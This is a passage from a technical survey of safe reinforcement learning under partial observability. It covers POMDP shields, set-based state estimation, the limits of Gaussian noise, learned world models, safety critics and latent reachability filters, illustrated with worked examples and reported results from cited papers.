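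Finding the region is hard because $n$ states can form up to $2^n - 1$ supports. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* avoids listing them all by using a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical formulas:

1. The solver searches for a simple policy, one that chooses actions from the latest observation alone, that wins from some support not yet in the region.
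2. The program adds the supports from which this policy wins.
3. It also adds a shortcut to the model, a fictitious action that stands for following this policy from now on. The shortcut leads to the goal from states where the policy wins and to an unsafe state from all others.
4. It repeats the search until the solver finds nothing new.

In the grid, the solver might first find the policy "drive right on 'no wall' and down on 'wall'". This policy wins from columns 2, 3 and 4 but sends a robot in column 1 down the stairs. No simple policy wins from column 1, because the robot must drive right in column 1 and down in column 4, and it gets the same reading in both. With the shortcut, the second search finds a policy that wins from column 1 by driving right once and then following the first policy.

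If a support is winning, every smaller support inside it is winning too, so the program stores only the largest winning supports. In one test, an agent had to avoid patrolling robots in a model with 5,976 states and about $10^{15}$ supports. The program computed a winning region in 167 seconds on a laptop, while a standard model checker hit the 15-minute limit. The search can miss some winning supports, which makes the shield stricter than necessary but still safe.

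### Attaching the shield to a learning agent

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues combined these shields with deep reinforcement learning, which they believed was new for partially observable problems. At every step, their program updates the support, looks up the allowed actions and removes all others from the agent's choices. The learning algorithm otherwise works as usual. Because the shield is computed from a model and not learned from experience, it protects the agent from the first episode onward. An agent that keeps trying all the allowed actions reaches the goal with probability 1, although there is no limit on how long that may take.

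They trained agents in six grid environments for 5,000 episodes each. The table gives the average number of violations for one learning algorithm, REINFORCE.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

An episode can contain at most one violation, so the unshielded agents failed in 63% of their training episodes. The theory predicts zero violations when the model matches the environment, as it did here, so the zeros don't show what would happen with a faulty model. The last row shows that agents can learn most of a shield's restrictions, but not all of them. Giving an agent the support as an extra input, without the shield, did not make it safe.

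Shields can also reduce how much data an agent needs. In a maze with traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it reached the exit after about 47 steps, so a learner would find the reward much sooner. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, an earlier version of the work by Carr, Jansen and colleagues, claims that shielded agents need an order of magnitude fewer training episodes. The later version claims only that shields may speed up learning significantly.

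The earlier version also shows an unshielded agent making the mistake from the grid example. The agent didn't know which column of the maze it was in, and it rated driving south as its best move because that was good in one column. It drove south twice and hit a trap.

The benefit varied between tasks. When the agent had to escape from a faster robot, a random agent reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it, and trained agents gained little from it. In a task with limited fuel, unshielded agents did better than shielded ones when episodes lasted only 13 steps, because they risked running out of fuel while the shield made the other agents turn back to recharge.

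### Larger models

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits a model into parts and computes a shield for each. Each part includes the states the agent could enter immediately after leaving it, so its shield also covers the crossing into a neighbouring part. The agent may take only actions that all the shields allow.

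| Environment | States | Time for the whole model | Time in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with traps, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Maze with traps, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Escape from a faster robot, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Interception, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

The mazes take a long time for their size because they have only a few distinct observations. Many squares look the same, and any combination of them can form a support.

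The paper claims that the method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones, but its state counts show a factor of about five, from 10,368 to 49,235, though one further environment was too large to count. Agents with the combined shields had no violations. They completed 75% of their runs during learning, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield, and both groups reached 95% afterwards. The splits were made by hand, mostly by cutting maps into quadrants.

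*Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* handles continuous states and real-valued actions by describing the set of possible states with a formula. In its main example, a robot approaches a wall with two openings, one between heights 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. A beacon reports the robot's height once, with an error of either +1 or −1, and the robot never learns which. If $w$ is the reading, adjusted for the robot's later moves, the true height is $w-1$ or $w+1$. The robot can steer until $w = 1.5$, which puts it at 0.5 or 2.5, each inside an opening.

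A program that stored only the interval from $w-1$ to $w+1$ could not certify this plan, because the interval also contains heights where the robot would hit the wall. A certificate that covers extra states is still correct, but having to cover them can make a certificate impossible to find.

The method's program, Verena, first works out which sets of states can arise over a few steps. It looks for formulas that recur with different numbers, such as the pair $w-1$ and $w+1$, and turns those numbers into memory variables. Then it searches for a strategy that maintains safety for every state consistent with the memory. It solved 29 of 30 problems from drone flight, robot navigation, landing and network control, either by finding a safe strategy or by proving that none exists. The median time was 15.6 seconds and the longest was 218 seconds.

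Verena accepts only models written in linear arithmetic, which excludes a robot whose motion depends on the sine and cosine of its heading. The search may also run forever, since the general problem is undecidable.

### From cells to continuous sets

Another approach to continuous states is to divide the space into cells and compute an ordinary shield for the resulting finite model. For each cell, the model must include every transition and every reading that is possible from at least one point in the cell.

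Carr, Junges and colleagues proved for finite models that extra transitions don't make a shield unsafe if it only has to keep the agent out of the unsafe set. (The sentence introducing their theorem states the condition backwards, but the theorem is correct.) The same reasoning applies to cells, but not to a shield that must also ensure the agent reaches a goal, because the only route to the goal might use a transition that the real system lacks.

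The extra transitions add up over many steps. Suppose the cells are 10 centimetres long, and each drive covers 25 centimetres with an error of at most 3 centimetres. A robot that starts somewhere in a known cell could be anywhere in a 70-centimetre stretch after ten drives without a useful reading. In the finite model, it could be anywhere in a 110-centimetre stretch. Smaller cells reduce the excess, but for a drone with a 12-dimensional state, even a coarse grid is too large to store.

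Set-membership estimation stores the boundary of the set of possible states instead of a list of cells. If a robot is between 2.0 and 3.0 metres along the corridor and drives 1 metre with an error of at most 0.1, it is then between 2.9 and 4.1. If a sensor with an error of at most 0.5 now reads 4.2, the robot must also be between 3.7 and 4.7. Together, these ranges place it between 3.7 and 4.1. With stairs at 5 metres, any further drive of less than 0.8 metres is safe, even with the 0.1 metre driving error.

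In more dimensions the exact set can have a complicated shape, so programs enclose it in a simpler one. *Set-based State Estimation with Probabilistic Consistency Guarantee under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) uses zonotopes, which are symmetric convex shapes with flat sides. A convex shape around two separate groups of states also contains the states between them, so a single zonotope would fail in the example with two openings.

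Once the estimation error has a known bound, a controller can use that bound. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) puts an envelope around the predicted path of the estimate and proves that the true state is safe as long as the estimate stays in a certain set. It also proves that a suitable command always exists within the motors' limits, which Vahs and colleagues had to assume for their particle-based filter.

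### Gaussian noise makes every state possible

These methods all need noise with a maximum size, and Gaussian noise has none. Suppose a robot stands 5 metres from the stairs, and on each step its motion noise has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The probability that one step carries it over the edge is below $10^{-54{,}000}$, but it isn't zero. Whatever the robot does, even if it waits, the foot of the stairs is a possible next state. A shield that permits only actions that are certain to be safe therefore has to block every action. A better sensor doesn't help, because the shield has to permit or block an action before the next reading arrives.

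*Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) points out that in linear systems with Gaussian noise, no controller can keep the position within fixed limits with probability 1, even if it knows the dynamics exactly. With such noise, a robot that runs forever is certain to leave a bounded safe region eventually, because its chance of leaving on each step is at least some fixed positive number. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves, under its own assumptions, that a system has a positive chance of staying safe forever only if there is a set of safe states that no possible disturbance can push it out of.

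Gaussian noise does less damage when it affects only the sensor. The readings then can't rule out any position, but the robot can still add up the limits on its motion errors. With errors of up to 3 centimetres per drive, it could be up to 3 metres off in either direction after 100 drives, however many readings it has taken.

The usual remedy is to cut off the tails. For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $n$ dimensions, a lemma in *Set-based State Estimation with Probabilistic Consistency Guarantee under Epistemic Uncertainty* implies that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every component stays within

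$$\pm\, \sigma \sqrt{2 \ln (T n / \delta)}$$

on all $T$ steps. For 1,000 steps in one dimension and $\delta = 0.01$, this is 4.8 standard deviations. A designer can treat the noise as bounded by that amount and use any of the methods above. The result is a guarantee again, but it holds with probability 99%, and the 99% comes from a noise model.

That probability depends on the tails of the noise distribution, which are the hardest part to measure. If the noise has the same variance but follows a heavier-tailed Student $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, the chance that it exceeds 4.8 standard deviations at least once in 1,000 steps rises from at most 1% to about 97%.

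The bound is also conservative because the set must allow for errors that all point in the same direction. If $\sigma$ is 1 centimetre, the set extends 4.8 metres in each direction after 100 steps without a useful reading, although the standard deviation of the accumulated error is only 10 centimetres.

However, the Gaussian's tails may be unrealistic. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) notes that engineers often use Gaussians for quantities they know to be bounded. For example, a wheel cannot slip 5 metres in one step. The framework cuts its Gaussian to a box that contains the disturbance at any single state with a chosen probability, which is a weaker guarantee than a bound for a whole run.

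### Is the caution excessive?

A support-based shield treats a one-in-a-billion danger the same as a one-in-ten danger. In the escape task, it blocked moves that would very rarely have led to a collision, and agents without it earned similar rewards. The problem is worse for a robot that recognises its surroundings with a neural network, because the network can mistake almost anything for anything else. If every output is possible in every state, no output can rule out a state. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, argue that a support-based shield can be too conservative to be usable for these systems.

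Defenders of shields reply that the guarantee doesn't depend on transition probabilities. Carr, Jansen and colleagues argue that these probabilities are often rough estimates, while engineers usually have a much better idea of which transitions are possible. The argument is convincing for walls and stairs. If the robot in the grid slips three times as often as its designer thought, the shield is still correct.

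But a designer who lists the possible transitions assumes that all others have probability zero, and data can't establish that. If a network never mistakes stairs for floor in 1,000 test images, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. If the designer lists that mistake as impossible, a single error removes the true state from the support, and the shield may then allow a fatal action. A Bayes filter that assigns the mistake a small positive probability would keep some probability on the stairs. So the reply works best where physics or geometry rules transitions out, and it is weak where the designer merely hasn't seen them happen.

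Scarbro and Mangal propose a compromise for finite models with known dynamics. They use labelled data to compute an interval for the probability of each network output in each state, then keep a set of beliefs that includes every belief consistent with those intervals. Given which actions are acceptable in each state, their shield allows an action only if its probability of being acceptable meets a chosen threshold under every belief in the set. In the grid, driving down is acceptable in columns 2 and 4, so after the first drive this probability is 0.9, and a threshold of 0.95 would block the action. If long slips happened once in 100 drives, the probability would be 0.99 and the shield would allow it.

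This shield improved safety over earlier methods in four test environments, but its guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds only with high probability over the training data. The guaranteed version was too slow for the largest models, and the faster version, which samples beliefs, lacks this guarantee. Both versions also need a list of states whose meaning the designer knows, and no such list is available when a neural network has learned its own state from camera images.

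## Learned summaries of the history in place of a belief

A robot that learns from camera images often starts without a list of states, a transition model or an observation likelihood, so it can't run a Bayes filter or a shield. It can still learn to compress its history into a fixed-length vector, called the latent state, and use that to choose its actions. With a belief, the risk is the probability assigned to the unsafe set. The numbers in a latent state have no such built-in meaning, so a designer who wants to limit the risk has to train another component to estimate it from the latent state.

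### Recurrent memory

The simplest learned summary is the memory of a recurrent neural network, which the network updates at every step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, a_t, o_t).$$

The Bayes filter has the same form, with the belief in place of $h$ and a rule derived from the model in place of $f$. A recurrent network learns $f$, usually by adjusting its weights to increase the return. The cleaning robot's exact belief over its three cells can be stored in two numbers, but training doesn't require the network to store it. If the robot has rarely been near the stairs, remembering evidence about them has rarely improved its return.

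Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Wasserstein Believer* that this compression can lose information and lead to poor policies. Researchers often add a second training task, such as predicting distant observations, which makes a good summary more likely. Avalos and colleagues note that no such task guarantees one.

A world model learns to predict its next latent state, along with the observation, the reward and often a safety cost. These training objectives are close to Sinha and Mahajan's two conditions for a sufficient summary.

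### A lower bound on the likelihood of the record

The natural way to fit such a model is to maximise the likelihood of the recorded observations, but that likelihood is an integral over every path of latent states. World models replace it with a lower bound that a computer can estimate. They have three parts:

- a transition model $p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_t)$, which predicts the next latent state before the observation arrives
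- a decoder $p(o_t \mid z_t)$, which predicts the observation from the latent state
- an encoder $q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_t, o_t)$, which infers the latent state once the observation is known

For a fixed starting state $z_0$, the log-likelihood of a record is

$$\log p(o_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) = \log \int \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_t)\, p(o_t \mid z_t)\; dz_{1:n}.$$

Multiplying and dividing by the encoder's density turns the integral into an average over paths that the encoder can sample:

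$$\log p(o_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) = \log\, \mathbb{E}_q\left[\, \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_t)\, p(o_t \mid z_t)}{q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_t, o_t)} \right].$$

The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Moving it inside gives the variational lower bound:

$$\log p(o_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) \;\ge\; \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_q\Big[ \log p(o_t \mid z_t) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_t, o_t)\, \big\|\, p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_t) \big) \Big].$$

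The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder can reproduce the observation from the latent state. The second, the divergence term, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, to penalise the encoder for inferring states to which the transition model assigns low probability. Training needs only samples from the encoder and the densities of the three networks.

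The gap between the two sides is the divergence from the encoder's distribution over paths to the exact distribution. This gap is rarely zero, partly because the encoder uses only observations up to time $t$, while later observations also carry information about $z_t$.

Some systems change the objective further. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds terms for predicting the reward and the cost and gives each term its own weight. With arbitrary weights, the total need not be a lower bound on any likelihood.

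### A good bound with a wrong belief

The encoder's output looks like a belief, but it may be miscalibrated even when the bound is high. In the distance sensor example, the robot's predicted belief is $N(0,4)$, the sensor reads 3 with noise variance 1, and the exact belief has equal humps near $+2.4$ and $-2.4$. As before, the robot is about to drive one metre towards a drop beyond $x = 3$. Suppose its transition model and decoder are exactly right, but its encoder can output only a Gaussian.

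| Encoder's output | Variational bound | Implied risk of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact belief, not available to the encoder | −1.93 | 34% |
| $N(0,\ 5.1)$ | −2.58 | 19% |
| $N(2.4,\ 0.8)$ | −2.62 | 67% |
| $N(-2.4,\ 0.8)$ | −2.62 | under 0.0001% |

The three Gaussians have almost the same bound, yet one implies a 67% risk and another practically none. With a more precise sensor, the two Gaussians on the humps would score far better than the wide one but would still tie with each other. An encoder with a richer family of distributions would do better. The latent state in SafeDreamer, for example, is partly discrete and can represent several alternatives at once.

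Rare dangers remain difficult even with a richer family. If the exact distribution assigns probability $\varepsilon$ to a danger, and the encoder omits that danger but is otherwise correct, the bound falls by only $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$. For a 1% danger, the drop is about 0.01, which is easily lost among the reconstruction errors of thousands of pixels.

Even if the gap were zero, two models could assign the same likelihood to every record but different levels of risk, as in Shaw and colleagues' "float" example. Many agents also keep only one sample from the encoder at each step, so their policy receives no information about the spread of the distribution. Avalos and colleagues criticise an earlier method for this.

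### Learning the belief itself

An alternative is to train a network to output the belief. Avalos and colleagues do this in three steps, which they repeat in turn:

1. They learn a latent model of the environment, including its hidden states.
2. They train a second network to imitate the exact Bayes filter of that latent model, one update at a time. Its output is a normalising flow, a simple distribution that a network bends into a more complex shape.
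3. They train the policy on the parameters of this learned belief.

The extra structure makes it possible to prove that the latent model closely reproduces the behaviour of the real environment and that the resulting beliefs are good enough to learn the optimal value function. However, the agent must have access to the true state during training, which a simulator or extra sensors in a laboratory can provide.

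These guarantees cover expected returns, not risk. The method is named after the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. Moving 0.1% of the belief by 5 metres, from the foot of the stairs to a safe spot, gives a belief only 5 millimetres from the original. So a belief can be very close to the exact one by this measure and still omit the whole risk of a fall.

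Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Bayesian Filtering*, keep the Bayes filter and learn only how to store its result. Their belief is a vector, called an embedding, from which a trained generator can draw sample states. One update works as follows:

1. The generator draws new particles from the embedding.
2. The known transition model moves them.
3. The known observation likelihood weights them.
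4. An encoder turns the weighted particles into the next embedding.

Because every update starts with new particles, copies of a few survivors can't accumulate as they do when a particle filter resamples.

The training target also differs from the variational bound, because the loss compares the generator's output with the true state after each update. Solinas and colleagues analyze the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the density that the generator gives to the true state. They show that its expected value is the sum of the uncertainty that no filter can remove, the information that the particles have lost, and the generator's own error. They train their generator with a different loss, flow matching, which teaches a network to turn random noise into sample states. Both losses are lowest for the same distribution.

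Overconfidence can't lower the expected log-loss. If the generator assigns zero density to a dangerous region and the true state lies there, the log-loss is infinite, whereas the variational bound would have dropped by 0.01. Milder errors still add only a little to the average log-loss, about 0.0014 when a 0.1% danger is estimated at 0.01%.

They tested the filter on tracking one or more evaders with a single range sensor whose readings aren't labeled by evader. With five evaders, the hidden positions have ten dimensions and there are 120 ways to assign the readings. The table gives an error score averaged over the coordinates (lower is better). The ensemble Kalman filter represents the belief as one Gaussian fitted to 100 sample states.

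| Filter | One evader | Three evaders | Five evaders | Time per update, five evaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Bayesian filter, 2,048 particles | 1.28 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 5.8 ms |
| Particle filter, 32,768 particles | 1.09 | 1.70 | 1.69 | 0.49 ms |
| Ensemble Kalman filter | 1.50 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.009 ms |

The particle filter is best with one evader but collapses with three. The Gaussian's good scores with several evaders are misleading for safety, because the score is computed separately for each coordinate. The Gaussian puts much of its probability where no evader can be, and with five evaders its average log-loss for the full position was 31.1, compared with 20.3 for the learned filter.

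The learned filter did worse when beliefs in the test differed from those in training, for example with evaders that followed walls. Its estimates provably converge to the exact ones as particles are added, but the proof assumes that the embedding reproduces every belief perfectly. The method also needs a known transition model and likelihood, which the robot with only a camera lacks. Solinas and colleagues suggest that learned models could replace both.

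### Putting a price on predicted cost

Most safe agents that learn from images don't try to recover a belief. They train a safety critic, a network that predicts the future cost from the latent state and an action. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, built an early system of this kind, Safe SLAC. Its world model predicts the cost as well as the image and the reward, and its safety critic learns to satisfy

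$$Q^c(z_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, c_t + \gamma\, Q^c(z_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) \,\big].$$

The policy then maximises $Q^r - \lambda Q^c$, where $Q^r$ is the predicted return, plus a bonus for varied actions. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a price on cost. After each episode with total cost $C$ and budget $d$, the program changes it to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\},$$

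where $\eta$ is a small learning rate. If the robot goes over budget, cost becomes more expensive.

Hogewind and colleagues report that the critic's predictions were too biased to set this penalty weight. When they used the predictions in place of $C$, the agent failed to learn safe policies, and they attribute this partly to the strong partial observability of the tasks. Using the actual cost of each training episode worked, but the agent then has to commit real violations before the weight responds.

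Safe SLAC was tested on six tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulations in which robots must reach goals without touching hazards. The budget was a cost of 25 per episode, so a policy that touched a hazard on 25 steps of every episode would count as safe. Safe SLAC stayed within the budget on nearly all the tasks. On one, it slightly exceeded the budget, and tripling $\eta$ fixed this. On another, the robot had to push a box that blocked its camera. Safe SLAC stayed within the budget there but earned little reward, while agents with other sensors did much better.

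SafeDreamer improved on these results by using the world model to plan. In one version, it samples many action sequences, simulates each from the current latent state and discards those whose predicted cost exceeds the limit. If too few remain, it ranks all the sampled sequences by predicted cost. It then samples new sequences similar to the best ones, repeats the process several times and carries out the first action. Another version uses simulated sequences to train a policy with a Lagrange multiplier, and is faster at run time.

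On five image-based tasks, the version with the trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method that samples several world models and trains on the worst predicted cost. Its cost was 94.3% lower than LAMBDA's, and Huang and colleagues describe the result as nearly zero cost. They evaluated five training runs per task, with ten episodes each. Even 50 episodes without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate of up to 6%, so these tests can't establish the low failure rates that a chance constraint might require.

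*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) still ranked SafeDreamer as the state of the art on image-based Safety Gym tasks, but noted that this family of methods struggles in large continuous spaces. Research has since moved to larger models and real robots. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video world model as the training environment for vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. A small network predicts the probability of contact at each step of a proposed movement. On a real robot arm, the method had the highest average rate of safe success across five tasks. Its scores can't be compared directly with SafeDreamer's because the robots and tasks differ.

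### Reachability inside the world model

A limit on total cost allows a certain amount of harm. A latent safety filter instead looks for states from which failure has become unavoidable and intervenes before the robot enters them. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train a classifier $\ell(z)$ on labelled images so that it is negative when a failure is visible and positive otherwise. They then solve

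$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\, \ell(z),\ \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim p(\cdot \mid z, a)}\big[ V(z') \big] \Big\}.$$

If the transitions are deterministic, $V(z)$ is the smallest margin the robot will ever reach from $z$ when it acts as safely as it can. Because $V(z)$ is a minimum over time, later safe steps can't offset a failure as they could in a sum of rewards.

The main example is a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. In a simplified version, the bag is held gently, has just been yanked, or has spilled. The classifier gives $+1$ to the first two states, since no sweets are on the table yet, and $-1$ to the spilled state. After a yank, every action leads to a spill, so $V = \min\{1, -1\} = -1$ even though the image still looks fine. A gently held bag can stay that way, so its value is $+1$. The filter simulates each proposed action for one step and replaces it with the safest action if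 the resulting state's value is too low.

The equation for the gently held bag is also satisfied by any value between $-1$ and $+1$. To get a unique solution, Nakamura and colleagues add a discount factor:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\, \ell(z),\ \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big] \Big\}.$$

This limits how early the filter can warn of a failure. If failure is certain in $k$ steps, the value is now $1 - 2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is negative only within 68 steps of the failure, or about 4.5 seconds at 15 steps per second. A threshold above zero gives an earlier warning.

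The average over next states matters more for safety. Suppose an action leads to a spill (value $-1$) with probability $p$ and otherwise to a state with value $+1$. Its expected value is $1 - 2p$, which stays positive until the risk reaches 50%. Nakamura and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 in one experiment, which on this scale would still allow a risk of almost 30%. They mention that CVaR or the worst of several samples could replace the average.

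The first test had an exact solution to compare with. A simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the filter learned from 2,000 recorded runs. It rated 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe. The car avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where that was still possible, compared with 246 for a similar method that received the true state. However, the image showed the car's position and the filter also received its heading. Very little was hidden, so the test measures how well the method learns from images rather than how well it copes with partial observability.

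In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one failed attempt, the learned values turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28. Over 50 attempts, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% without preventing the robot from finishing. A safety critic that predicted the risk of a violation did worse. With one threshold, the robot failed in 28% of attempts. A stricter threshold lowered that to 22% but left the task unfinished in 70%.

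More of the state is hidden with the real bag of sweets, because the camera can't see how the sweets lie inside. The team recorded 1,300 runs, including 150 deliberate spills, and labelled the images by hand. A policy trained on risky demonstrations often spilled about 85% of the bag. With the filter, all but one of the runs that still spilled anything lost less than 5%. The world model in this test used only the last three frames, or a fifth of a second, so it kept no record of what had happened to the bag earlier.

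Nakamura and colleagues note that even an exact solution would guarantee only that the robot does its best to avoid failure within its own representation of the world.

Users can also change what counts as a failure at run time. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), they do this by providing an image of the outcome to avoid. The filter compares the latent state with the encoded image, and conformal calibration sets a threshold on how similar the two may become. With a chosen probability, the threshold recognises a state that the user would consider similar to the image. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration covers the similarity measure but not the value function, which decides whether to intervene.

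### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

A world model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a model trained on data in which a car never entered a forbidden rectangle. When the model simulated a drive into the rectangle, the imagined car jumped to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction would let the real car drive in.

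Their filter, UNISafe, therefore treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state, each as a Gaussian, and measures how much they disagree. On familiar data they should agree, while on new data they have had no common examples to learn from. The measure subtracts the noise that each network expects. For two networks whose one-dimensional predictions have means $\Delta$ apart and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

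$$u = \ln \frac{2}{1 + e^{-\Delta^2 / (4\sigma^2)}}.$$

If the two networks' means are 2 apart, $u$ is 0.38 when both expect noise of 1, but 0.05 when both expect noise of 3. A familiar event therefore doesn't count as unfamiliar just because it is unpredictable.

The filter adds $u$ to the latent state and replaces the margin in the reachability equation with

$$\tilde{\ell}(z, u) = \min\{\, \ell(z),\ \kappa\,(\epsilon - u) \,\},$$

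where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. The margin is negative if the classifier sees a failure or if the disagreement exceeds $\epsilon$. Solving the equation with this margin steers the robot away from states that would lead to an unfamiliar situation later, as well as from those that are unfamiliar already.

Conformal calibration on held-out runs sets the threshold $\epsilon$ so that, with a chosen probability, at most a small fraction of the steps in a new run from the same source will exceed it. This limits false alarms but does not bound how many truly unfamiliar predictions the filter misses, because the designer has no examples of those to calibrate on.

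The threshold worked well in a test where the car's training data contained no failures. The filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it classified correctly to 43%.

Seo and colleagues then had a simulated robot arm pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives percentages over 1,000 starting positions.

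| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps on which the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent safety filter | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| UNISafe with a measure that doesn't subtract noise | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

The version in the last row failed slightly less often than the standard one but left many more attempts unfinished. The standard version still failed in one attempt in five. The team also tested the filter on a real game of Jenga, in which a robot repeated 50 action sequences that had previously brought down the tower. The filter prevented more collapses than the ordinary latent filter did.

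Seo and colleagues point out that predictions can be wrong even in situations the data covers, and that their statistical guarantee applies to the detector, not to the whole filter. If the encoder leaves a danger out of the latent state, networks trained on that state will still make matching predictions about the danger.

### Predicting only the next violation

An agent may not need a world model if it only has to predict whether an action will soon cause harm. Liu and colleagues use this idea in their risk gating, where a network estimates the probability $\hat\rho(a)$ that action $a$ will soon cause a violation. For their simulated diabetes patients, the network used a window of eight readings, or 24 minutes.

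The estimate does more than rule out actions above a threshold. The controller trains five critics, each of which predicts the return of every action, and combines the highest prediction $Q^+$ with the lowest, $Q^-$:

$$Q^{\text{gate}}(a) = \big(1 - \hat\rho(a)\big)\, Q^{+}(a) + \hat\rho(a)\, Q^{-}(a).$$

If the predictions for an action range from 2 to 10, its score is 9.2 at a risk of 10% and 8 at a risk of 25%, the default threshold. The risk affects the score only when the critics disagree. If all five overrate a risky action equally, only the threshold and a penalty in the training reward can keep the agent from choosing it.

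In 98% of steps, the estimated risk of an action was on the same side of the threshold as the "true" risk, which Liu and colleagues computed with the controller's own formula, using the next measured blood sugar instead of the predicted one. This agreement shows that the network predicts the next reading well, but it doesn't establish that the formula measures medical danger correctly.

The controller was also not the safest by every measure. Adults spent 4.2% of the time with low blood sugar under risk gating, compared with 11.6% under a belief-based planner and 2.2% under PPO, a standard learning algorithm without a safety component. However, PPO left them with high blood sugar for longer.

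The second set of tests used two navigation tasks from Safety Gym.

| Method | Goal task: reward | Goal task: cost | Circle task: reward | Circle task: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11.4 | 110 | 25.2 | 278 |
| Belief-based planner | −0.7 | 102 | 9.5 | 237 |
| PCPO, a constrained method | −0.7 | 6 | 3.1 | 52 |
| Risk gating | 5.4 | 37 | 10.9 | 106 |

Risk gating had the highest ratio of reward to cost on both tasks. But a high ratio doesn't guarantee that cost stays within a limit, and risk gating's cost was about 1.5 times the usual budget of 25 on the first task and over four times the budget on the second.

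Liu and colleagues also bound the difference in value between an idealised form of their method and one that uses the full history and the true risk, but the bound doesn't limit the probability of a violation. With a discount factor of 0.99, it multiplies errors in the risk estimate by 100 and errors from the short window by 10,000.

The method has no belief whose uncertainty it could plan to reduce, so it assigns no explicit value to waiting for another sensor reading. The designer must also choose the threshold, the penalty and some of the input features for each task. If the prediction horizon is too short, the method can miss the last chance to avoid harm. For example, if a heavy robot needs five seconds to stop and the network predicts only two seconds ahead, the estimated risk rises only when every action is already dangerous. The controller can then only choose the action with the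 lowest estimated risk.

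## When the learned state leaves out what makes the situation dangerous

A learned latent state may have no variable for what makes a situation dangerous. For example, a world model trained on camera images of a pan on a hot plate may predict those images well enough without representing the temperature. A safety filter that uses this latent state then can't account for uncertainty about the temperature. By contrast, a robot whose model includes a belief over its position can calculate the probability that it is near the stairs and wait for another reading, even when it doesn't know exactly where it is.

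Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Towards Safe World Models*, 2026) distinguish latent states that are sufficient for a task from those that are sufficient for safety. Two histories can lead to the same predicted reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. Robot arms often face this problem. According to the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), most world models for these robots rely mainly on images, which often don't reveal slip, friction or the pressure on a part during insertion.

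In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) study two kinds of gap and test each on a real robot arm. In an estimation gap, the current observation doesn't reveal a safety-critical quantity, such as a pan's temperature. In a prediction gap, a failure is easy to see once it happens, but the model can't predict which actions will cause it.

### A pan of wax

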